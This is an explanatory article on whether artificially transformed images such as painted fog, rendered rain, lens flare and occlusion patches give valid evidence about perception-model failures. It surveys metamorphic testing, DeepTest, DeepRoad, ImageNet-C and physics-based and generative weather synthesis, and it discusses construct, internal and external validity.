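# Do unrealistic image transformations give valid evidence about how perception models fail?

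## How do transformed images test a perception model, and what makes such a test valid?

A perception model is a learned model that turns camera or other sensor data into outputs such as an object's name, its location, an outline of which pixels are road (a segmentation), or a steering angle. Engineers usually score these models on photographs with known answers. Most of these photographs show ordinary conditions, because fog, glare and heavy rain are less common and harder to collect. Testers therefore often alter existing photographs by adding fog to a clear street, darkening it, or covering part of a pedestrian, and then run the model again. Many of the altered photographs look artificial, so a model that fails on one with added fog may also fail in real fog, or it may fail only on that picture.

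The procedure varies little from study to study:

1. Choose a seed image, meaning an original image whose correct answer the tester knows.
2. Apply a transformation, an operation that alters the seed image to imitate a condition or disturbance. Papers also call it a perturbation, corruption or augmentation.
3. Set the severity, the strength of the effect, often on a scale of one to five.
4. State what the model should output for the altered image. Usually this is the same answer as before, within some tolerance.
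5. Run the model on many such images and count the outputs that break the rule.

Developers test with transformed images mainly because real test data are scarce. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety-critical systems often have to be evaluated before any data from real use exist, and that even large collections of real data contain very few examples of the unusual weather and lighting that matter most. Driving more does not solve this. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can call for fresh evidence. Transforming an image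 costs much less, and the new image inherits its correct answer from the seed image, so nobody has to label it.

### Metamorphic relations

The whole test depends on that inherited answer. To call an output wrong, a tester must know the right one, and nobody can write down the right steering angle for every picture a camera might produce. Software testers call this the oracle problem. To get around it, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998, reposted 2020) that testers take a test the program has apparently passed, build a second test from it, and check the two outputs against each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that the sine of −0.7 must be its negative, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug.

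A rule of this kind, linking the outputs for an original input and an altered one, is a metamorphic relation. For a driving model *f*, a set of seed images *I* and a set of transformations *T*, the simplest version is

$$f(\tau(i)) = f(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in I \text{ and } \tau \in T.$$

In words, the same road in different weather should get the same steering angle.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property of the function under test. The sine rule meets this definition because it is a theorem, but the fog rule is only a rough assumption about the world. Fog doesn't move the bend in the road, but a sensible driver slows down in it, so the rule could hold for steering and fail for speed. A violation therefore reveals a defect in the model only if the transformation left the correct answer unchanged. It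 reveals a defect in how the model handles fog only if the image also resembles real fog in the ways that affect the model's output.

### DeepTest and the objection to it

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early use of the idea on driving models. It tested three steering models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had placed well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Tian, Jana and colleagues altered the competition's road images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. They made the fog and rain by combining filters from Adobe Photoshop.

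Strict equality would have flagged every harmless wobble, since a car can follow a bend safely at slightly different angles. So they allowed some slack. For image *i*, let $\hat\theta_i$ be the human-labelled steering angle and $\theta_{ti}$ the model's prediction on the transformed image. The output passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{orig},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered images and λ is a number the tester picks. On the paper's scale a value of 1 stands for 25 degrees. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so at λ = 5 its prediction had to miss by about 14 degrees to count as a violation.

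At that setting, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across the three models, including 4,448 under fog and 741 under rain. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, as raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the rain violations from 6,133 to 63 and the fog violations from 9,018 to 2,801. The team also checked the reported errors by hand and marked 130 as false positives because the model's steering was safe. This check assessed the steering and did not establish whether the fog looked realistic.

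As a second safeguard, the team dropped a simple transformation, such as a large rotation, from the count when it pushed a model's average error far from its usual level, because the correct angle might have changed too. They exempted rain and fog, reasoning that weather should not change the correct angle. Yet in a later experiment in the same paper, Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10 on clear images and 0.18 on foggy ones. That gap of 0.08 exceeds 0.05, the loosest limit they tried for simple transformations, so the safeguard would have excluded fog. But a model that cannot cope with fog would show the same rise in error as one tested on images whose correct angle had changed, so the safeguard could not have distinguished the two. The fog count therefore depends on the assumption that fog leaves the correct angle unchanged.

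Tian and colleagues acknowledged that their rain and fog pictures "may not be exactly reproducible in reality" because of factors such as the position of the sun and the angle and size of the raindrops. They expected better image processing to make such pictures more realistic.

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, whereas real fog gets denser with distance. They also objected that the rain was just lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the windscreen or lens and blurs the view. The dispute centres on their conclusion that when a model fails on such a picture, the tester can hardly tell whether the flaw lies in the model or in the test. They replaced the filters with a generator trained on real footage of snow and rain, but conceded that it might drop trees or cars from the scene. They also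 conceded that they had no good standard for judging the realism of its output, and printed sample images for readers to judge.

### Five things "realistic" can mean

"Realism" covers several properties, and an image can have one without another. Ruck and colleagues' definition, for instance, includes at least three requirements. A transformed image must be perceptually and statistically indistinguishable from a genuine image of the condition, and it must preserve the content of the scene.

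The weakest of the properties is *recognisability*. An image is recognisable if a person can confidently give it a label from the model's task, however artificial it looks. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid test input this way. They distinguish recognisability from realism, noting that a digitally modified picture of a dog might still be recognisable as an animal and look extremely unrealistic. That picture could be a fair test of an animal classifier, but the result may not show how the classifier handles dogs in the real world.

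*Label preservation* means that the correct answer for the seed image is still correct for the transformed one. An image can be recognisable without meeting this condition. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, one generator turned a house-number 5 into a digit that people read as a 1, so the digit was recognisable but its original label was wrong. If a transformation blends photographs of a cat and a truck in equal parts, neither label is clearly right, so *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) treats its failure counts for such blends as upper bounds. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people judge label preservation and realism separately, and records how often they could not decide on the label.

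*Visual realism* is the degree to which people cannot tell a transformed image from a photograph of the real condition. Most complaints about fake-looking rain are about visual realism. Users shown altered driving scenes from *AutoMT* (2025), a system that automates metamorphic testing with language models, found that some were blurry and unnaturally smooth and did "not resemble a real driving scenario". But a convincing image can also make a bad test. If a generator adds convincing snow but also removes a parked car, the test marks an object detector wrong for correctly reporting no car.

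*Statistical similarity* is closeness to real images by some measure computed on pixels or on features from a trained network. Programs can calculate it, unlike people's impressions, so testers often use it as a stand-in for the other properties. *TestifAI* (2026) uses Kernel Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through such features and gives lower values for closer sets. One combination of four effects scored 0.043 and a combination of three scored 0.088, so adding effects does not always move images further from the originals. Such measures can also miss what matters to a person. Some of Riccio and Tonella's generated images passed two automatic checks, but people saw only an incoherent patchwork.

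Last comes *physical plausibility*: the depicted condition could occur in the world in that form. DeepTest's fog fell short here whatever its looks, because its density ignored distance. The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, edited photographs so that the subject appeared in feasible or infeasible surroundings, such as a Yorkshire terrier on a lake shore or on an oil rig. A good edit makes the oil-rig dog look photographic, and the scene remains one that hardly anybody will meet. (Their study concerned images for training classifiers, where feasibility mostly changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. It does not follow that the distinction is equally harmless in testing.)

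*TestifAI* also ties plausibility to the dataset, the choice and strength of the effects, and the application. A view tilted by 30 degrees is routine for a drone, but on a car it suggests a broken camera mount. A label such as "50 millimetres per hour" is not enough to validate artificial rain, even when engineers make it with sprinklers or simulate it in detail. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both that the rain is realistic and that it affects perception as real rain does.

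### Where an unrealistic image does its damage

Social scientists have long grouped the ways a study can mislead by type of validity. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to machine learning. One type, statistical validity, concerns whether the sample is large and clean enough to trust the estimate. Artificial images can undermine each of the other three types in a different way.

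Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement represents the concept in the research question. For example, a study might ask how well a model performs in rain but measure its performance on photographs with pale streaks. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, list threats to construct validity, two of which apply to this example. The measurement may leave out part of the concept, as the streaks leave out the wet windscreen and the reflections on the road. It may also include something that isn't part of the concept, such as hard-edged lines that no camera records in real rain.

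A test has internal validity to the degree that the supposed cause, and nothing else, produced the effect. If a model steers badly after the tester adds rain, the cause may be poor visibility or some by-product of the editing. The *DeepRoad* results for a model called Autumn are suspicious. On generated rain, Autumn produced 5,279 inconsistent steering angles with a tolerance of 10 degrees and the same number with tolerances of 20, 30 and 40, while another model, Rwightman, went from 656 to none over the same range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn suffers because it has no memory of earlier frames. The editing could also be the cause, because Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. A generator that redraws each frame separately can make textures jump from one frame to the next, which would scramble the flow whether or not the result looked rainy. The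 experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the study. For transformed images, the key case is transfer, meaning that a result found on them also holds under the real condition. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, describe two ways transfer can fail. A test that is harsher or stranger than reality raises false alarms, and engineers then investigate failures caused by the test itself. A test milder than reality gives false confidence, which is worse because engineers don't investigate when a model passes. Artificial streaks on a dry lens could easily cause both errors, since one model might fail because of their sharp edges and another might pass because the images lack the blur that would have made it fail. DeepTest scored steering predictions on recorded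 images, whereas in a closed-loop test the model's outputs move the vehicle and change what it sees next, so a single bad prediction can fade away or grow into a crash.

These labels are easy to confuse. Sjøberg and Bergersen examined 83 software-engineering articles that discussed threats to construct validity, and found that three-fifths of the passages under that heading dealt with something else. *DeepRoad* also mislabels a threat, listing poor image quality under external validity alongside the small dataset and simple models. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger dataset and a wider choice of models would help with generalisation, but neither would improve the quality of the streaked images.

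### A fault, a ranking or a rate

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts the view from educational testing that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. On this view, an image is not valid or invalid in itself. The paper expresses the pattern as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements *M* of a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, support an inference *I*. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Testers who use transformed images draw three different inferences, often from the same numbers.

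The most modest conclusion such a test can support is that the model has a fault. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses the term "debug testing" for testing that looks for faults in order to remove them. The tester may pick any inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, however rare. But a program can fail only on inputs that its specification covers, because any output is acceptable for other inputs. For a driving system, the nearest equivalent of a specification is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions (such as weather, road type and speed) in which engineers intend it to work. If they intend it only for clear weather, a wrong turn in a blizzard does not count as a failure.

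"Fault" is hard to define. Frankl and colleagues observe that programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and that many different changes could work. In a learned model the usual fix is more training, which makes it even harder to say what was broken. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on images with artificial weather they had generated, which reduced its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in artificial fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in artificial rain. They measured the improvement on further images with the same effects, so the results show that the model learned to handle the filters, but not whether it improved in real fog and rain.

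A second inference is that one model is more robust than another. This can hold even when the images are quite unrealistic, provided the artefacts worsen both models' results about equally. Work on ordinary photographs gives this some support. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images but kept their order. Altered images are a harder case, because an artefact can favour one design. In the DeepTest figures at λ = 5, Rambo was by far the worst of the three models in fog, with 4,112 violations against Chauffeur's 201, and the best in rain, with 27 against Chauffeur's 650. Rambo's input is the differences between three consecutive frames. If the rain filter put the same streaks on every frame, subtraction would remove most of them, and Rambo's good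 result would be due to the filter, since moving drops on a real windscreen would not cancel out in this way.

The hardest inference to support is that the model will fail at a certain rate in the field. Estimating that rate is the purpose of operational testing, which Frankl and colleagues describe as drawing inputs from the same statistical distribution that the software will meet in use. Debug testing may find many failures, but it gives no defensible estimate of reliability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, similarly criticize methods of testing neural networks that ignore this distribution, because they can waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever see. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) aims to estimate accuracy in use by sampling from operational data, while still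 finding many failures.

Written out, the rate is a weighted sum over conditions *c* and severities *s*:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{c,s} P(c,s)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c,s).$$

A transformed-image test can at best estimate how often a model fails in a given condition, and only if the artificial condition is as hard for the model as the real one. How often the condition occurs, and at what severity, has to come from records of actual use. These frequencies can matter as much as the quality of the images. Suppose fog covers 2 percent of driving, and a model fails on 5, 20, 40, 60 and 75 percent of images at five rising severities. A tester who uses equal numbers of images at each severity will report a failure rate of 40 percent in fog, which adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. If four-fifths of real fog is of the mildest severity and the rest is of the next, the failure rate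 in fog is 8 percent, which adds 0.16 points. The tester's estimate would be five times too high even if every image were a real photograph.

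## How are artificial rain, fog, glare and occlusion made, and where do they differ from the real thing?

That calculation assumed images as good as photographs. How close test images come to that depends largely on the technique. The simplest technique paints an effect over the picture by a fixed rule, without using any information about the scene. Physics-based rendering estimates the distance to each surface and computes how the weather would change the light from it. Image translation trains a network on real bad-weather footage and uses it to redraw the picture. The newest image editors redraw the picture from a written instruction.

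### Painting over the picture

A pixel rule needs only the photograph and a few numbers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known set of images made this way, ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 corruptions at five severities each. Its weather group is fog, snow, frost and brightness.

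An adapted copy of the code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software library, makes "fog" by drawing a random cloud pattern, adding it to the photograph and rescaling the result to fit the normal brightness range. For a full-sized photograph at the mildest severity, the original gets a weight of about 40 percent and the cloud 60 percent. At the highest severity, the split is 25 to 75. Severities three and four use the same split and differ only in the texture of the cloud. The weights don't change with distance, as they would in real fog, so a kerb two metres away and a hill on the horizon get the same ones.

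The other weather effects are just as simple. For snow, the code turns random noise into specks, smears them in one direction, whitens the picture and adds the specks on top. This imitates falling snow but doesn't add any to the ground or other surfaces. For frost, the code blends in a stock picture of ice. The "brightness" effect only makes images brighter, so the set doesn't simulate night.

Hendrycks and Dietterich defended images like these by arguing that people cope easily with distortions they have never met, such as a new Instagram filter, and that a robust classifier should too. Fog that looks wrong is a reasonable test of how a model handles unfamiliar changes in general. But they also described their corruptions as ones frequently encountered in natural images, and offered the benchmark as a guide to which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Synthetic fog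 needs a closer link to real fog to serve those purposes.

Two general-purpose libraries, imgaug and Albumentations, add similar effects to any photograph. Albumentations draws rain as semi-transparent lines, then blurs and darkens the picture to suggest wet weather. The user can set the slant, length, width and colour (light grey by default) of the streaks. imgaug adds one to three layers of snowflakes. Albumentations has two fog effects, one made of patches placed regardless of depth and one that thickens with distance, so a study that reports only "Albumentations fog" leaves out whether the fog varied with distance.

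*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a specialised library for driving models. It has 38 static effects in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, changes of geometry, graphic patterns, colour changes and effects generated by neural networks. It also has moving effects, some of which the program creates by taking a video clip of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare against a green background, making the green transparent and laying the rest over the camera's view. The severity setting changes the clip's opacity from 20 to 100 percent. Low-severity rain therefore has the same drops, but fainter, whereas real light rain has fewer and smaller drops.

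### The fog equation

Fog does two things to a view. Droplets scatter some of a surface's light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera from the air in between. The standard model adds the two together:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here *J* is the brightness of the surface on a clear day, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *I* is what the camera records. The transmission *t* is the share of the surface's light that gets through. It shrinks exponentially with distance *d* because each metre of even fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. β sets the thickness of the fog.

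For a dark surface with *J* = 0.2 in fog with *A* = 0.8 and β = 0.03 per metre, *t* is about 0.74 at 10 metres, so the camera records 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.36. A flat overlay that mixes the picture and the fog colour in equal parts gives 0.50 at every distance.

| Distance | Transmission *t* | Surface in fog | Surface under a flat 50% haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
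| 23 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The overlay matches real fog of this thickness at about 23 metres, but it is too foggy for closer objects and too clear for more distant ones. The error in contrast matters more for a perception model. Transmission also scales the difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the wall behind, so at 50 metres real fog would leave 22 percent of that difference, while the overlay leaves 50 percent. A detector could therefore pass the overlay test and still miss distant pedestrians in real fog, or fail the test on a nearby car that real fog would barely hide.

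ImageNet-C's fog has the same mathematical form as the equation but doesn't account for distance. At the mildest severity, *t* is 0.4 everywhere in the image, and a random cloud pattern replaces *A*.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used the equation to add fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. One advantage of the equation is that β has a physical meaning. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5 percent, which is 2.996/β, so the fog in the example has a visibility of about 100 metres. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, so β must be at least about 0.003.

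Finding *d* for every pixel is hard. Cityscapes comes with distances estimated from pairs of photographs taken side by side, and these estimates have large holes and severe errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches and fitted a flat plane to each patch that had enough reliable distances. They then filled in the other patches from neighbours of similar colour. Mistakes in these distances are easy to see in the result. If the depth map puts a dark lamp post at 100 metres instead of 20, the equation gives it a brightness of 0.77 instead of 0.47, and the post looks much too pale.

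The model also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks. It further assumes that the light in the air is constant across the scene, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally true only by day. At night, each street lamp lights the fog around it, and a single value of *A* cannot reproduce this.

Testers can now apply the equation to photographs without depth data. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used the MiDaS network to predict depth from a single ImageNet picture. They also used depth to simulate other corruptions, such as motion blur. When a camera moves during an exposure, nearby objects smear more than distant ones, but ImageNet-C's motion blur smears everything equally.

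These techniques also use different scales of severity. Kar and colleagues matched many of their levels to ImageNet-C's, so that level three of their fog and level three of ImageNet-C's fog change the picture by the same amount on a pixel-based similarity score. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how many metres of visibility each level corresponds to. In PerturbationDrive, three people set the top level of each static effect just below the point where they could no longer tell how to drive. A tester can look up how often a given severity occurs only if it is measured in a physical unit, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour.

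### Early checks on rendered snow and rain

Methods based on physics can still produce unconvincing images, and two research groups compared their results with real weather. *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training* (von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, 2019) used depth maps to rebuild each photographed scene in three dimensions, then filled the space in front of the camera with virtual snowflakes. The snowfall rate set the number and size of the flakes. The program moved them according to wind, gravity and the car's speed, and averaged about 30 instants within one exposure to produce motion blur. For fog, it dimmed red, green and blue by different amounts because droplets affect each wavelength differently.

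They also photographed real fog in the autumn and real snow over the winter. The simulated snow matched the photographs well. By adjusting the simulation until it resembled a photograph, they could estimate how fast the real flakes had been falling and how strong the crosswind was. They never matched the fog exactly, because the clear and foggy photographs would have needed the same lighting, time of day and white balance. Tiny errors in the depth map also left visible bright or dark spots, and they concluded that simulated fog would remain inconsistent until depth maps improved.

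Von Bernuth and colleagues made the comparison by eye, judging pictures they had made themselves. Still, the results show why fog is hard to validate. One snowflake can be compared with another, but fog changes every pixel, so a fair comparison needs the same scene with and without it. They also ran an object detector on their images, and its average precision (a score that combines missed objects and false detections) fell from 70.5 percent to 3.7 percent as the snow and fog thickened. Without matching photographs of real fog, we can't tell from that drop whether the rendered fog was as hard for the detector as real fog.

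Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, used a physics-based method to simulate rain and asked outsiders to judge the results. Most raindrops are too far away to see individually. The team calculated that at 50 millimetres of rain an hour, only 1.24 percent of the drops in view would cover a pixel or more. The program renders the rest as a thin haze, using a formula like the one for fog. For each visible drop, it simulates the path and adds a matching streak from a library of computer-rendered ones.

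It then calculates how bright each streak should be. A falling drop gathers light from a 165-degree view, like a wide-angle lens, so its brightness depends on the surroundings. Real streaks are sparse and visible mainly against dark backgrounds, whereas a simple overlay draws uniform grey lines that appear even where real rain would be invisible.

Tremblay and colleagues compared this method with image translation by a neural network, and with a hybrid that ran the network first and added simulated rain afterwards. They showed 67 people 42 pictures, six from each source, and asked how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were:

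- real photographs: 0.77
- network alone: 0.68
- hybrid: 0.52
- physics alone: 0.44
- three earlier methods: 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08

Carefully simulated streaks made the network's pictures less convincing. One likely reason is that the physics-based method left the road dry and the sky unchanged, and people look for changes in both. In a follow-up with 52 of the participants, falling rain and wetness were the main features that made real photographs look rainy. The network's pictures conveyed wetness well but falling rain badly. Another possible reason is that many cameras hardly record falling rain. The real rain pictures in nuScenes, the driving dataset the team trained the network on, show gloomy skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible streaks.

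Six pictures per method is a small sample, and the ratings measure only visual realism, which did not predict how much the images would reduce a model's accuracy. A depth-estimation network did only slightly worse on the translated images, which people had rated the most realistic. Its error on the hybrid images was 80 to 100 percent higher than on physics-only images with the same rainfall. For object detection, the translated images were about as hard as physics-based rain at 100 millimetres an hour. A tester's conclusion about how badly rain affects the depth model would therefore depend on which method they used.

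### Learning the weather from footage

The network in that study was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts that train against each other. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing rain.

In DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepTest's filters with a type of GAN called UNIT. It doesn't need matching pairs of photographs, which is useful because nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment in sunshine and in snow. One encoder compresses sunny pictures and another compresses snowy ones, both into a shared numerical code for the content of a scene. Each kind of weather also has its own generator, which turns the code back into a picture. To add snow, the program encodes a sunny picture and decodes it with the snow generator.

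Training has three goals. A picture passed through its own encoder and generator should come out unchanged. The discriminator should not be able to distinguish generated snow from real snow. A picture converted from sunny to snowy and back should match the original. This last goal makes the generator less likely to alter the road, but it does not guarantee that every object survives.

The training footage largely determines what such a system can generate. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a 29-minute YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from a 69-minute video of hard rain. They removed frames showing windscreen wipers by hand, so the generated rain scenes lack wipers, which regularly cross the view of a camera behind a windscreen. A generator can also learn accidental features of its footage. If the snowy road has less traffic than the sunny one, deleting cars helps to fool the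 discriminator. Tremblay and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own GAN. Many of its rainy training pictures had blurred drops on the lens, and the network learned to blur the whole image, whereas real rain blurs only distant objects. It also added a pole's reflection to a road that had no pole.

A basic GAN gives the tester no control over how hard it rains. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, used a later design, MUNIT, which encodes the content of a scene separately from its "style". The tester can apply many rainy styles to one street, or use the same style for every street. But a style is a list of numbers that can mix light, rainfall and cloud patterns, so the tester can't increase the rainfall alone.

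Li and colleagues searched the possible styles for those that produced the most numerous and varied steering errors. This finds faults efficiently, but if some styles make the generator produce strange textures that confuse the steering model, the search will favour those styles. The "critical" weather it finds could then result from a weakness in the generator.

### Editing by instruction

Most recent image editors change a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "Transform this image to show heavy rain with wet road surfaces". Many are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures. To make an edit, the model starts from noise, or from a noisy version of the photograph, and removes the noise in many small steps, each guided by the instruction and the original photograph. Flux Kontext, one of the editors Ruck and colleagues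 tested, uses a closely related technique called flow matching.

An editor of this kind learned what wet streets look like from its training pictures, so the tester doesn't need to supply a depth map or rainy videos. It can add puddles, headlight glow and snow on roofs in one step. The vision-language models that Ruck and colleagues used as judges accepted far more of the editors' pictures than of the rule-based ones. But the editor redraws the scene, and nothing guarantees that a particular car will stay in place or appear at all. In one foggy picture from the editor Qwen, the fog thickened properly with distance and the traffic lights glowed through it, but a black car and a white van had vanished.

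The two approaches tend to fail in opposite ways. Ruck and colleagues had language models sort the judges' reasons for rejecting images. An unrealistic appearance was the only reason in 97.5 percent of the classifications for imgaug, while a change to the content of the scene was the only reason in 74 percent of those for OpenAI's editor. Testers can usually spot an unrealistic effect at a glance, such as grey lines meant to be rain, but they have to compare the edited image with the original to find a change in content, such as a missing van.

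Severity is also hard to control, because "heavy rain" in an instruction does not correspond to a rainfall rate, and two editors may render it differently. Ruck and colleagues left this problem for later work.

### Four parts of rain

"Rain" in a photograph is a combination of effects, and each technique handles some of them better than others.

Most rain overlays draw falling streaks, although many real cameras barely record them. A streak's length depends on exposure time, and its slant depends on the wind and the car's speed.

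**Drops on the lens or windscreen** can impair perception more because they stay in place and hide part of the view. PerturbationDrive simulates them as semi-transparent particles that land, merge and slide downwards. Real drops also bend light, so each contains a small distorted view of the scene, and they are usually out of focus. ImageNet-C's extra "spatter" effect paints water drops pale turquoise regardless of what is behind them.

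**Wet surfaces** reflect brake lights and signs imperfectly and upside down, and their shine can hide lane markings. Overlays and Tremblay and colleagues' physics-based method leave out these effects. GANs and editors include them but do not compute where each reflection should fall, so they can add a reflection of a pole that does not exist.

Rainy weather also changes **the light**. Clouds soften shadows and dull colours, but a seed image taken on a sunny day keeps its hard shadows however many rain streaks are painted on it. Darkening the picture can make it less realistic, because a real camera compensates for dim weather with a longer exposure or more amplification. Tremblay and colleagues therefore restored the average brightness after adding rain. Some of the rule-based rain pictures that Ruck and colleagues examined had only a blue tint, with no visible rain or wet surfaces.

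### Glare

Imitating low sun raises three problems. The first is that the sun's position in the image has to match the shadows. Its position depends on the time of day and the direction of travel, and when the sun is ahead of the car, shadows point towards the camera. A program that places a flare at random can easily contradict them. People may not notice the mismatch, and it is unclear whether a perception model would.

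Lens flare is the string of pale circles and streaks that light makes as it bounces between the pieces of glass in a lens. The Albumentations library draws a sun disc with a default radius of 400 pixels and adds six to ten flare circles. The real sun is only about half a degree wide, so in a picture 1,920 pixels across with a 60-degree view it would be fewer than 20 pixels wide. The rest of the bright patch in a real photo comes from light spreading in the lens, in dirt on the glass and in the sensor, so its size varies from camera to camera. The library also has an option that imitates the optics more closely, but the default is a simple semi-transparent overlay.

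That overlay doesn't reproduce sensor saturation. A pixel can record light only up to a maximum, so any differences above it are lost. For example, if a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.6 and the wall behind it 0.7, on a scale that ends at 1, glare that adds 0.5 to both makes the camera record 1 for each, and no program can recover the difference. A half-transparent white overlay gives 0.80 and 0.85 instead, which leaves the pedestrian faint but visible. Detecting the pedestrian under the overlay therefore doesn't show that a model can cope with saturation.

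### Rectangles, mud and parked vans

The easiest way to hide part of a picture is to cover it with a rectangle. DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, used a single small rectangle to imitate something blocking the camera and many tiny black ones to imitate dirt. PerturbationDrive includes similar patches, called cutout masks. Such patches can show whether a model depends too heavily on one region of the picture, but their edges are far sharper than those of real dirt.

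Mud on a lens is so close to the camera that it is completely out of focus, so it appears as a soft dark smudge, often with some light coming through. At its two highest severities, ImageNet-C's spatter paints brown blobs with slightly blurred edges. This is closer to real mud, but the scene around the blobs stays clear.

Objects in a scene can also hide one another. A parked van that hides half a pedestrian stands on the road, casts a shadow and is itself something the detector should report. The hidden part of the pedestrian also changes as the car carrying the camera moves. Kar and colleagues reproduced this kind of occlusion indoors by moving a virtual camera through a 3D model of a room until, for example, a plant stood in front of a fridge. The occlusion is natural, and the program can calculate exactly how much of the fridge remains visible. But the method needs a complete 3D model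 of the scene with its objects labelled, which an ordinary photograph doesn't come with.

Where artificial raindrops are placed matters as much as how they look. PerturbationDrive can place its drops over the parts of the picture that most influence the model's output. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but real drops aren't concentrated on those parts, so the resulting failure rate will usually overstate how often the model fails in real rain.

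### Why a dark photograph is not a night photograph

At night, light comes from different sources than it does by day. Street lamps light patches of the road, headlights shine into the lens, windows glow, and the areas between them may be black. Multiplying every pixel of a daytime picture by 0.2 darkens it but keeps the sun's shadows and leaves the lamps off, so the result looks like a dim afternoon.

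A darkened daytime photograph also has less noise, relative to its brightness, than a photograph taken in low light. A sensor counts particles of light, and the count varies randomly by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 particles varies by about 100, or 1 percent, while one that collects 100 particles varies by about 10, or 10 percent. Darkening a daytime photograph by a factor of 100 keeps the original 1 percent noise. Kar and colleagues' low-light effect reduces the brightness and then adds both this kind of noise and the noise of the camera's electronics, but it does not add any lamps.

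Image-editing models can add lights to a darkened scene, but the results vary. Flux Kontext often made the scene almost completely black, so the objects a model was supposed to find disappeared. The better pictures from Gemini and Qwen had street lights and headlights and kept the road visible. Even in those, the editor had to invent what each lamp would have lit.

### Effects that move, and effects no picture contains

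Weather effects that look convincing in a single image can look wrong in video. If a program draws a new random fog pattern for each frame, the fog jumps 30 times a second at normal video speed. Snowflakes drawn this way appear and vanish instead of falling. Errors in estimated depth can also make fog pulse. A GAN or image editor that redraws each frame separately can cause similar flicker, which may be what disrupted the steering model Autumn in the DeepRoad tests.

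PerturbationDrive avoids some of the flicker by storing the overlay's frames in order and matching each to the right moment in the simulation. The same drops also continue from one frame to the next. But the clip is pre-recorded, so it doesn't change with the car's speed, whereas real rain and snow seem to rush towards the windscreen when a car speeds up. The clip's snow also passes in front of every object, including a lorry that should hide some of it. Tremblay and colleagues and von Bernuth and colleagues dealt with both problems by including the car's speed and the distances in the scene.

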